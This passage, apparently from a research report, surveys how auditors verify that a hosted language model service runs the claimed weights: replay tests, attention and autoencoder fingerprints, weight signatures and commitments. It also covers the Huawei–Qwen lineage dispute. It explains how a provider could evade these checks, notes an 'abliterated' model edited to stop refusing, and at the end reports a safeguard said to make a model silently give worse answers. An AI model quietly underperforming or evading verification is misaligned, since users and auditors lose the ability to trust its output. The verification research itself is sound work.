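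### Random projections: Activation-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues compress the activations differently. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, which turns a list of D activations, a, into a much shorter list of k numbers:

f = Pa

The provider saves f. The verifier computes her own version, f̂, from the reference copy and measures the distance between them, ‖f − f̂‖. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random projections roughly preserve distances, so activations that were far apart usually stay far apart after compression. The verifier sets the threshold by measuring the distances that honest configurations produce.

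The researchers report accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a sample from an altered service scores as more suspicious than a sample from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For a 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, activations from two tokens gave an AUC of 0.9997. An auditor cares most about thresholds that produce few false alarms against honest providers, and the AUC was 0.985 when the researchers counted only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%. With four tokens, both figures rounded to 1.

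Storing the KV cache at 8 bits is a subtler change. This cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The table shows how many bytes per token the provider had to save for the verifier to detect that change with an AUC of 0.999, again counting only false alarm rates below 1%.

| Model and processors | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type for both sides | 0.31 | 0.63 |
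| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type for both sides | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types | 7.25 | 32 |

TOPLOC's record therefore contains enough information to reveal quantization. TOPLOC's original design failed to detect such changes, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to its use of one set of thresholds for every model.

### The shared-seed test

Token-DiFR, the other method in the same study, needs only the answer and the seed that the provider used to choose its tokens. Many services choose each token by adding a random number to every logit and taking the largest total:

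chosen token = the i with the largest ℓ(i) + T·g(i)

The random numbers g(i) follow a Gumbel distribution, whose shape gives each token exactly the probability it would have under ordinary sampling at temperature T. Because the seed fixes these numbers, a verifier who knows it can add the same ones to the reference copy's logits and see which token should have won. If her copy picks token v and the provider returned token c, the score is

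δ = [ℓ(v) + T·g(v)] − [ℓ(c) + T·g(c)]

For example, suppose "red" has a logit of 2.0 and "blue" has 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the next word should be "blue". A provider that returned "blue" scores 0, and one that returned "red" scores 0.3, the difference between the totals. Rounding differences of a few thousandths could not have changed which total was higher here, but they could if the totals were almost tied. The verifier caps very large scores and averages over many tokens.

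With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched the verifier's choice. But a slightly altered model often matches more than 95% of the time, so detecting the change takes many tokens. Detecting the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC of 0.9993 took 300 tokens, and counting only false alarm rates below 1% lowered the AUC to 0.977. The next table uses this stricter measure for four kinds of change to the same model.

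| Change | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens | Token-DiFR, 1,000 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit KV cache | 0.998 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Wrong random seed | 0.506 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.507 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Neither test detected the small change in temperature, but Token-DiFR detected it within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same processors and serving software as the provider.

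To use the test on ordinary traffic, the verifier needs to know the provider's sampling procedure and either set or learn the seed. At temperature 0 there is no random number to add, so she only has to check that each token was the most likely one. A provider could evade this check by running the claimed model for requests at temperature 0 and a substitute for all others.

### Text the model read but did not write

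The activation tests missed the wrong seed because a seed affects only which token the software picks after the model has scored them all. For the same reason, a matching activation record shows only that the claimed model produces those activations when it processes the text, whatever the text's source. If a cheaper model wrote the answer and the claimed model then read it, the record would be genuine and the verifier's copy would reproduce it. Karvonen and colleagues call such a match a proof of "reconstructability" rather than of authentic generation, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for TOPLOC.

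Karvonen and colleagues argue that such a provider would gain little, because it would still have to run the claimed model. By their own figures, though, it could save money if the substitute is cheap enough. If a model reads three to five times as fast as it writes, reading an answer costs roughly a fifth to a third as much as writing it.

The shared seed closes most of this gap. With the seed fixed, the claimed model would pick one particular token at almost every position, and a substitute's text has to match nearly all of those tokens. Many different texts can have the same average token probability, so a substitute can more easily pass a test that checks only that average. In the experiments, a simple adjustment to the substitute reduced one such test to near chance, while Token-DiFR stayed accurate.

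Token-DiFR also works on saved answers. If users keep their answers and seeds, an auditor can choose which to check long after the provider sent them, so the provider can't know in advance which answers will be audited. The method has not been tested on services that use speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. The researchers sketch a version for one such procedure, but it requires the provider to record how it produced each token.

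### Faults at honest providers

Honest providers have their own reasons to run these checks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K2 model, and many companies host it. When Moonshot compared the hosts with its own service, some reached only 61% to 72% similarity in how the model called tools (outside programs such as a search engine). The test software sends each host the official prompts and compares when the model calls a tool and what it sends to the tool, according to EvalScope's documentation page, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

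These differences can arise by accident. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results with the published weights and vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls in response to 4,000 prompts, with no formatting errors. The engineer described the first vLLM results as "broken". An auditor who saw only those results could easily have suspected a substitute model.

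Moonshot AI has since added other tests. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists a mathematics exam whose long answers can reveal KV cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The company also plans a public leaderboard of hosts. All of these tests measure behaviour, so they can show that something is wrong but not which part of the system caused it.

Replay can narrow down the cause. If the activations don't match, the fault is in the weights, the input or the arithmetic. If they match but the shared-seed test fails, the fault is probably in how the software picks tokens. The 2025 Anthropic bug that produced stray Thai and Chinese characters and obvious syntax errors in code was of the second type. It affected the choice of tokens after the model had scored them, so an activation record would probably have matched.

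Karvonen and colleagues simulated a milder fault, in which the software picked 1% of tokens uniformly at random from the model's 2 or 32 most likely. Token-DiFR detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging its scores failed to detect the two-token version, because 99% of the tokens were normal. Counting only the most extreme scores separated the faulty service from honest ones perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

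They also tried Token-DiFR on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using 2,000 prompts at temperature 0. Groq's score was close to that of the full 16-bit model and SiliconFlow's was close to that of an 8-bit version, as each provider advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format and system prompt. This probably explains much of the difference, so their scores are evidence of a different configuration but not of different weights.

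### When hardware looks like a different model

The choice of processor and serving software can also change a model's answers. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) ran the same weights on 30 combinations of serving program, attention software and graphics processor. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the probability of "yes" was 38% on one system, 50% on another and 56% on a third. At temperature 0, the first system would answer "no" and the third "yes".

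The researchers collected thousands of prompts that might produce such differences and trained classifiers to recognise each component from the text of the answers. At temperature 0, the classifiers identified the serving program, attention software and processor correctly every time, and for one model 113 prompts were enough. The table shows average accuracy across three models when the service samples at random.

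| Component | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 80% | 76% | 25% |
| Attention software | 71% | 46% | 17% |
| Processor | 78% | 58% | 33% |

A sufficiently sensitive test can therefore tell two honest services apart even when both run the claimed weights. An auditor who recorded the reference on one type of processor could mistake the same model on another type for a substitute. She could also use the classifiers to work out which system the provider probably uses, then record the reference on the same one. That requires access to similar systems, which Wimbauer and colleagues consider infeasible for the proprietary systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

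Differences between honest systems can be as large as those from quantization. In the *DiFR* experiments, Qwen3-30B-A3B at full 16-bit precision had an average Token-DiFR score, excluding infinite scores, of 0.06 on Hugging Face's software. A 4-bit version on vLLM averaged 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results because they judged the difference too large to treat as noise. Their detection rates for this model therefore apply only if the auditor is willing to reject an honest service that runs on Hugging Face's software.

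The auditor may not have to tolerate these differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs gave results identical down to the last bit when the processor type, software, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model across processors were all the same. The exceptions were a few quantized models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a service is running, so the provider would mainly need to record one extra number per step, the batch size.

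The verifier doesn't need the same hardware as the provider. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding decision of several Nvidia graphics processors, and checked it on a complete run of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With such a program, an unexplained difference in the last digit would be evidence against the provider's account, but the verifier would still have to find out whether the model, the software or the reported batch size was wrong.

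Exact matching might also detect when the claimed model read a text but did not write it. Reading a text in one pass and writing it token by token can produce different rounding errors, so exact records of the two would not usually match. A provider could still make the claimed model process a substitute model's text one token at a time, but that would take about as much computation as having it write the answer. Cankaya did not test this use.

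### Attention patterns

All the methods so far compare raw numbers. Some researchers have instead tried to use descriptions of what those numbers do as fingerprints. These descriptions come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

One such description comes from attention, the part of a language model that decides how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A model has many attention heads in each layer, and each head produces a table of these weights for every prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ATTNDIFF*, look at how the tables change when one word reverses a sentence's meaning, for example from "parallel lines never intersect" to "parallel lines always intersect". The method has four steps:

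1. Run both versions of the sentence through the model and subtract one set of attention tables from the other.
2. Reduce each table of differences to its three largest singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns.
3. Join these numbers across all heads and layers, and repeat for 60 pairs of sentences. Each row of the resulting table, F, describes one pair.
4. Compute the similarity of every row to every other row, K = FFᵀ, and compare K with the same table for the other model, K′.

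The comparison uses a measure called CKA:

CKA = tr(KK′) / √(tr(KK) · tr(K′K′))

Here tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries, and both tables have had their averages subtracted. The score is high when sentence pairs that affect one model in similar ways also affect the other in similar ways. Both tables are 60 by 60 whatever the models' sizes, so the method can compare models with different numbers of layers.

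Fine-tuning barely affected the score. Six models that other developers made by further training Llama 2 7B, one of them on about 700 billion tokens, scored above 0.98 against the original. Pruned versions did too. In the clearest comparisons, unrelated models scored below 0.22.

A larger trial with 36 related and 33 unrelated models gave less clear results. With a threshold of 0.25, the method recognised every related model, but its precision of 82% implies that about 8 of the 33 unrelated models also matched. A match at that threshold therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 4 in favour of a related model. With a threshold of 0.90, the method produced no false matches but missed 8 of the 36 related models. Its AUC was 0.988, almost the same as the 0.987 of an earlier method that compares activations directly.

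Like the ownership marks, attention patterns are evidence of lineage, so an auditor can't use a match to tell the audited version from a fine-tuned one. The method also requires the attention tables. An auditor who has the weights can compute these herself, but she could then detect any change by hashing the weights file. The method is therefore more useful for tracing a suspected copy than for checking a live service.

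### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders describe activations in terms that people can often understand. An autoencoder is a small network trained to turn a model's activations x into a much longer list of numbers, f, and then rebuild x from it:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The function σ and the training push most entries of f to zero, so only a few are active for any token. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, and might find that one responds to legal language and another to names of cities. An auditor might hope to list the claimed model's features and the service's features in the same way, then compare the lists.

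The list depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B with the same data, changing only the random seed. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. If an auditor trained one autoencoder on the reference copy and another on the service, most features could differ between the two lists even if the models were identical.

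Some of this disagreement may be avoidable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, pair each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another and average the similarity of the paired directions. With TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of features active, they reached about 0.80 on a language model, where 1 would mean identical features. Paulo and Belrose had found TopK autoencoders less consistent than an older type, but the two groups used different measures. An average of 0.80 also does not mean that 80% of the features are the same.

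Two autoencoders can find different features that describe the same activations. Suppose one finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other finds (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their average agreement is 0.80 and they share no direction, but either pair can describe every point in the plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real models. Individual features often changed with the seed, but groups of them covered the same low-dimensional spaces each time. The features that did reappear carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token.

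An auditor could therefore compare only the stable features, or compare the spaces instead of the features. That would reduce false alarms, but a good identity test also needs features that other models lack. A feature is less useful for identifying a model the more it reflects something every capable model has to learn. For example, two models trained on similar text may both have a feature for legal language. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models of different sizes used different components to carry out much the same algorithms.

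Easily interpreted features may not depend on training. A network with random weights still receives each word as a distinct list of numbers, so an autoencoder could find a feature that responds to one word, and a researcher could give it a sensible label. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in trained models mostly responded to rare details of wording. As with the saliency maps that survived randomisation, a convincing label is not evidence that a feature identifies the model.

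### One autoencoder for both models

Variation between seeds stops mattering if the auditor trains one autoencoder, fixes its weights and applies it to the activations of both the service and the reference copy. Any difference in the features must then come from a difference in the activations, so the features can't reveal a change that the activations don't. They can only make the record shorter or easier to interpret.

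In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) builds an identity test from internal activations. For each token, the provider runs a public autoencoder on the activations of one layer and records the 32 strongest features. It sends the answer with a hash that fixes all these records. The verifier then picks random positions and asks to see their features. Because the hash is sent first, the provider can't wait for this request before deciding which model to use for the records.

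The verifier compares the features with reference values for a public set of 96 prompts. For each prompt, the score is

z = (1/32) Σ |fⱼ − μⱼ| / σⱼ

where fⱼ is the strength of feature j in the provider's record, μⱼ is its reference strength, and σⱼ is how much it normally varies between honest systems. A feature with a reference strength of 3.0 and a normal variation of 0.2 adds 0.5 to the sum if the provider reports 3.1, and 5 if it reports 4.0. The verifier averages the scores and rejects the claim if the result is too high.

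Liu tested three open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. For the smallest, Liu set the threshold at 1.509, the highest score among 112 honest samples. If those samples are independent and typical of honest services, the false alarm rate is probably below 2.6%. All 17 substitutes failed the test, including some that Liu trained to imitate the claimed model's activations. The closest scored 4.19. Saving the records added at most 2.1% to the computing time when the server handled 32 requests at once.

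This is a research prototype, and no deployed identity test appears to use autoencoder features. It also has the main weakness of activation records. A provider can pass the test by running the claimed model to produce the features while sending users a substitute model's answer. Liu argues that this saves almost no time, since it took 97% as long as honest service in the one system tested. But that figure could be lower on other hardware, and the hash does not prove that the claimed model wrote the answer.

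## Signatures computed from model weights

An auditor who receives a model's weight file can compare its weights with those in the reference copy, without replaying answers or collecting activations. The right comparison depends on whether she is checking that the model is unchanged or that it descends from another.

### Exact hashes and robust signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string called a hash. Changing one bit of one weight changes about half the bits of the hash, and the chance that a different file has the same hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A matching hash is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that the file is the one the auditor examined.

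A hash mismatch shows only that the files differ somewhere. An hour of fine-tuning, a conversion to another file format and a different model all produce hashes equally unlike the original hash. To avoid mismatches caused only by file format, the auditor can hash the weights themselves in an agreed order and precision.

A company that suspects a rival of copying its model can't rely on a hash. The rival has probably trained the copy further, so the hashes will differ whether or not the accusation is true. The company needs a robust signature, which stays nearly the same when someone fine-tunes, prunes or quantizes a model but differs between models trained separately. Because it tolerates such changes, a robust signature, like a durable ownership mark, can't confirm that a model is unchanged.

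### Different weights, same function

A copy's weights can look nothing like the original's even without further training. Take a network with two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·max(3x, 0) + 5·max(−x, 0)

The file lists the first unit's weights as 3 and 2 and the second's as −1 and 5. Listing the second unit first changes the file and its hash but not the sum. Ten hidden units can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and each layer of a large language model has thousands of units.

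Attention heads allow another kind of change. A head multiplies each token's activations by a matrix Q to get a query and by a matrix K to get a key, then compares tokens by multiplying queries with keys. The result depends only on the product QKᵀ, where T means swapping rows and columns. If someone replaces Q by QR and K by KR⁻ᵀ, for any invertible matrix R, then R cancels out:

(QR)(KR⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QRR⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

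For example, let Q be the column (2, 1), K the column (3, 4) and R the number 2. The new columns are (4, 2) and (1.5, 2). Every stored number has changed, but QKᵀ still has the rows (6, 8) and (3, 4).

Many current models rotate queries and keys according to each token's position before comparing them, which leaves fewer choices for R. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) lists rescaling, sign changes and reordered heads as the changes to Q and K still possible within a layer of such a model.

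A robust signature should use invariants, quantities that these changes don't affect. In the example, the length of Q times the length of K is about 11.2 and QᵀK is 10, both before and after the change. However, different models can share an invariant. The columns (1, 2) and (4, 3) also give 11.2 and 10, but their QKᵀ has the rows (4, 3) and (8, 6), so the head would behave differently unless someone reordered the rest of the model to match.

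### HuRef

HuRef, a method that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, relies on the observation that a model's weights, treated as one long list, keep nearly the same direction once the main training has settled. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) describes HuRef's two scores. The simpler one is the cosine similarity of two models' lists, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Reordering a model's units ruins this score, so the second score combines weight matrices with the embeddings of a chosen text (the numbers that represent its tokens) in ways that cancel out reordering and changes like R. HuRef can also turn the result into an image, so that people can compare models by eye.

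The second score was 0.995 for Vicuna, a lightly fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B. It fell to 0.226 for Llemma, which other developers made by training the same model on about 700 billion more tokens. Published scores for the same model also differ. For WizardMath, another descendant of Llama 2, the simpler score is 0.025 in the *SELF* paper, which took it from an earlier study, but 1.000 in Li, Tong and colleagues' *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026). An auditor would need to know exactly how a HuRef score was computed before treating it as evidence.

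HuRef's result also depends on the text. Zhang and colleagues showed that someone could raise the similarity of two unrelated models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B, from 28% to 95% by choosing the text, without changing either model. Ordinary choices of text can have a similar effect on methods that compare activations. REEF, one such method, gave Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Pythia 6.9B a similarity of 0.23 on a set of factual questions and 0.68 on film reviews.

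### SELF

SELF avoids this problem by using only the weights. It computes two matrices for each of a model's first eight layers:

X₁ = QKᵀ and X₂ = QᵀK

SELF takes the 256 largest singular values of X₁, which measure how far the matrix stretches space in perpendicular directions. It also takes the 256 largest eigenvalues of X₂, the factors by which the matrix scales vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged. Reordering and changes like R affect neither set. SELF scales each list to unit length and joins the lists into a signature of 4,096 numbers. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their signatures, and the models count as related if it is below 24.

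| Model compared with Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| 4-bit version | 0.004 |
| Version tuned to follow instructions | 0.633 |
| "Abliterated" version, edited to stop refusing requests | 0.633 |
| Version trained further on mathematics | 13.2 |
| Version trained further on code | 21.0 |
| Mistral 7B, the closest unrelated model tested | 44.9 |

The "abliterated" version and the ordinary instruction-tuned version are equally close to the original, to four decimal places. The edit probably didn't change the query and key weights of the first eight layers, which are the only weights SELF uses. This is the right result for a dispute about copying. But if an auditor had measured how often the model refused dangerous requests, SELF would still show a clear match for a version that no longer refused them, whereas a hash would reveal the change.

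SELF also matched three DeepSeek models to the Qwen and Llama models they came from, with distances below 5. DeepSeek calls these models distilled because they learned from a larger model's answers, but they started from Qwen's and Llama's weights. SELF detected that starting point, so the result doesn't show that it can detect a model trained from scratch on another model's answers.

To measure error rates, Zhang and colleagues took 65 models, derived from seven base models, from the LeafBench benchmark. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a match is for a related model than for an unrelated one.

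| Method | Accuracy | Related models recognised, at a 1% false match rate | Likelihood ratio of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 99.6% | 97.9% | 98 |
| HuRef, second score | 98.3% | 88.8% | 89 |

SELF's accuracy is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the threshold of 24 after finding that it worked best on this benchmark. But any threshold from 22 to 26 gave accuracy above 99%. SELF failed mainly on a model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama's weights. HuRef did better in Zhang and Goldstein's trial on LeafBench, recognising 94.3% of related models at the same false match rate, so SELF's advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table.

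SELF also survived deliberate changes to the model. Reordering a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, throughout moved its signature by only 0.005, and applying changes like R to eight layers moved it by 0.026. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B specifically to change its signature moved it by less than 17, even after the model had become much worse at predicting text. An attempt to imitate Qwen2.5-7B's signature left the model about 53 away from Qwen, though a more determined attempt might get closer.

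### Testing for independent random starts

SELF and HuRef both produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for a match. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how often unrelated models would look as similar as the two being compared. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independently drawn random weights. The test treats training data and settings as fixed, so two models trained on the same text count as independent if their starting weights were drawn separately. A model trained from scratch to imitate another's answers also counts as independent of it.

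The test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the weights of model A are to those of model B.
2. Randomly reorder A's hidden units, along with their connections, and measure the similarity again. Repeat this T times.
3. Calculate how unusual the original similarity is: p = (1 + number of reordered copies at least as similar to B as A is) / (T + 1).

Random initialization sets the starting weights of all hidden units in the same way, and the usual training algorithms update a unit the same way regardless of its position in the list. Training was therefore as likely to produce any reordered copy of A as A itself, a property called exchangeability. If B is unrelated to A, A's rank among the copies is random. But if B descends from A, each unit of B still resembles the unit at the same position in A, and reordering destroys this resemblance.

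The p-value is exact, so if the models are independent, it will be 0.01 or lower 1% of the time, whatever data their developers used. With 99 copies, p can't go below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster version. It pairs each hidden unit in A with the most similar one in B and checks whether the pairs are in the same order in both models. It converts that agreement directly into a p-value and combines the results from all the layers.

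The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. Public records showed that 69 pairs were related and 141 were not. The faster version of the test gave all 69 related pairs p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of the number format used. In a sample of four unrelated pairs involving Llama 2 7B, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

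Comparing outputs worked much less well. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, but two independently trained models had next-token probabilities closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were.

To check that the test wasn't merely detecting similar training, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the OLMo 7B architecture on the same text, but from different random starting weights and in a different order. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The exact tests gave p-values between 0.06 and 0.93, so the models still looked independent despite having almost the same training history.

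### Changed architectures and deliberate disguise

These guarantees depend on how A was trained, but not on how B was. A developer who builds B without using A's weights can't make a false match more likely, however they train B. The test can still miss a copy. If someone fine-tunes A and then reorders the hidden units, the reordering doesn't change the model's behavior but makes its p-value unremarkable. A high p-value is therefore evidence of independence only if nobody has tried to hide a connection. The test also requires both models to have the same architecture, because it compares units by their position.

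Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for cases where the first fails. In many language models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, called the gate and the up projection. Reordering the gates apparently changes the model's output unless the up projections are reordered in the same way. The test pairs the two models' units once by their gates and again by their up projections, then checks whether the pairings agree. Reordering the units changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree.

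This second test has no proven false match rate. Its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would be, but 141 pairs are too few to confirm a false match rate of one in a million. It found every related pair, even after the researchers replaced any one of a model's 32 feed-forward blocks (which contain these hidden units) with a wider block trained from scratch. It also works on parts of models. Meta had said it made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which layers the smaller model had probably inherited from the larger one. Zhu and colleagues also found changes that preserve a model's output but defeat HuRef.

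A match between models A and B on either test could mean that B was fine-tuned from A, that A was fine-tuned from B, or that both came from a third model, and neither test can distinguish these cases.

### Traces of the random start

These tests can recognise a descendant only if training leaves some trace of the starting weights. To study that trace, Li and colleagues fed random tokens to untrained models and recorded which token each model ranked most likely to come next. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token ranked first for 10.2% of inputs, although the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. Changing the random starting weights changed which token ranked first most often. The effect was far weaker in a small Llama-style model, where the most common top-ranked token came first for less than 0.1% of inputs.

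A weak version of this bias survived training. The SeedPrint method feeds random inputs to two models and finds the parts of the final hidden layer whose values tend to be high in both. It then tests whether those values rise and fall together in the two models across inputs, counting a p-value below 0.01 as a match. All four small models trained on about 10 billion tokens matched their own starting weights. None of the four comparisons with another model's starting weights produced a match, even though all the models had seen the same text in the same order.

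Further training can weaken the match. After 500 billion tokens of extra training, CodeLlama still matched Llama 2 7B, but with a p-value of 0.002. If the method approximates unrelated models accurately, about 1% of them will match by chance, so a match has a likelihood ratio of at most about 100.

Zhang and Goldstein suggest why the trace survives. Some changes to the weights, such as rotating all the model's internal directions together, don't affect its answers. Training adjusts the weights to improve the answers, so it doesn't push them toward changes of this kind, and in these respects the weights should stay close to their random starting values. The argument is exact only for some training algorithms, not including the widely used AdamW.

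A test of this idea used four models with 291 million parameters each, one for each combination of two sets of random starting weights and two sets of training text. Two models matched if and only if they had the same starting weights, regardless of the text they had learned from.

Their method, MDIR, finds the rotation that best aligns two models' token embeddings and measures how close it is to a simple reordering. The p-value is approximately

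p = n! · exp(−c²/2)

where n is the number of embedding dimensions and c measures the agreement, up to a maximum of n. The factor n! allows for the method's choice of the best among all possible reorderings. In one test, the researchers deleted a small Qwen model's embeddings and trained new ones for a different set of tokens. With n = 896 and c = 325.9, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The rest of the model had evidently pulled the new embeddings back into the old arrangement. A number this small assumes that unrelated models align completely at random, so an error in that assumption or in the software is a far more realistic source of a false match.

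### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

A 2025 dispute shows how hard a similarity score can be to interpret without a reliable error rate. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI published an analysis accusing Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged that Huawei used upcycling, which means copying the weights of an ordinary model into a larger mixture-of-experts model and training the larger model further.

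The accusing paper, Yoon, Chun and colleagues' *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), uses a very simple signature. For each layer, it calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each of the query, key, value and output attention matrices. This gives four profiles per model, each with one number per layer. It then rescales the profiles to remove differences in overall size and calculates their correlations.

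| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among the 12 models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' feed-forward profiles also looked similar. The method gave similar profiles for models known to be related, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model and the smaller model Alibaba had upcycled to make it.

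Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. According to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder reported that an archived copy remained.

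The accusers also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code, Zhang (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost. Huawei said it had used open-source code, as is common practice, and had followed the licences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025). The notice is evidence that Huawei reused Qwen's code, but only weak evidence that it reused Qwen's weights, because a company can run another developer's code on a model it trained from scratch.

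The correlation is harder to assess. Together, the four profiles reduce each layer's many millions of attention weights to four numbers. Profiles that follow a similar trend from the first layer to the last will correlate strongly whether or not the models are related. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 6 have a correlation of 0.99. Similar designs or training methods might produce similar trends. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, not far below 0.927, and they did not measure how often independently trained models score that high.

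Li and colleagues tested the standard-deviation method on small models whose history they knew. It gave a score of 0.950 to a model with a different random start, which they counted as a false match, and only 0.489 to a true descendant further trained on code. The first score shows that a score above 0.927 can arise without shared weights. But Yoon and colleagues had warned that their method might be unreliable for models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the errors may not carry over to models the size of Pangu.

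The method has done well with larger models. In Zhang and Goldstein's trial on LeafBench, it recognised 99.2% of related models at a 1% false match rate, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 99. But they note that the benchmark lacks models enlarged from smaller ones, which is the kind of descent alleged here. It is also unclear from the published summary whether 0.927 would have counted as a match.

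The similarity is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that Huawei copied Qwen's weights. Both models' weights are public, so researchers can compare individual hidden units or embedding dimensions, as Zhu and colleagues' second test and MDIR do. The paper that made the accusation did not include such a comparison. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models and, in February 2026, still listed it under "models of unclear origin".

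### The file and the service

The Pangu dispute concerned files that anyone could download. An auditor of a hosted service usually has only the file the provider chooses to give her, and the provider's servers may load a different one. A hash, SELF and the independence tests would find the same perfect match whether or not the servers load her file, so the likelihood ratio for deployment is 1, however small the p-value. A digital signature on the file would show who supplied it but not which machines use it.

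## Linking the evidence to the system that serves users

To apply a finding to a hosted service, an auditor has to show three things:

1. The system she examined matches a fixed record.
2. The record has not changed since the examination.
3. The answers users receive come from the system in the record.

A commitment can establish the first two. The third needs attestation, a cryptographic proof or replay on a reference copy.

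### Commitments

*ExpProof* used a commitment to fix the weights of a small model. The provider of a hosted service has to fix the whole configuration, for example by publishing

C = H(H(weights), H(system prompt), H(filters), H(settings), H(software), s)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and s is a secret random number. The provider cannot find a second configuration with the same C, so publishing C prevents it from changing the record later. The number s keeps the contents private. Without it, anyone who knew the other hashes could test guesses at a short system prompt.

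Many schemes arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, so that the provider can reveal one part and keep the rest secret. With four parts, the published value is

C = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)))

To show that c is the committed system prompt, the provider reveals c, H(d) and H(H(a), H(b)), and the auditor recomputes C. If the commitment covered about a million parts, she would need only 20 hashes besides the part itself.

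A commitment to the weights alone would miss many changes that matter. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable, released in June 2026. According to the system card, the service would silently give worse answers if a classifier detected that someone was using Fable to develop frontier language models. The weights and any hash of them could stay the same. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposed proof system, therefore has the provider commit to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule.

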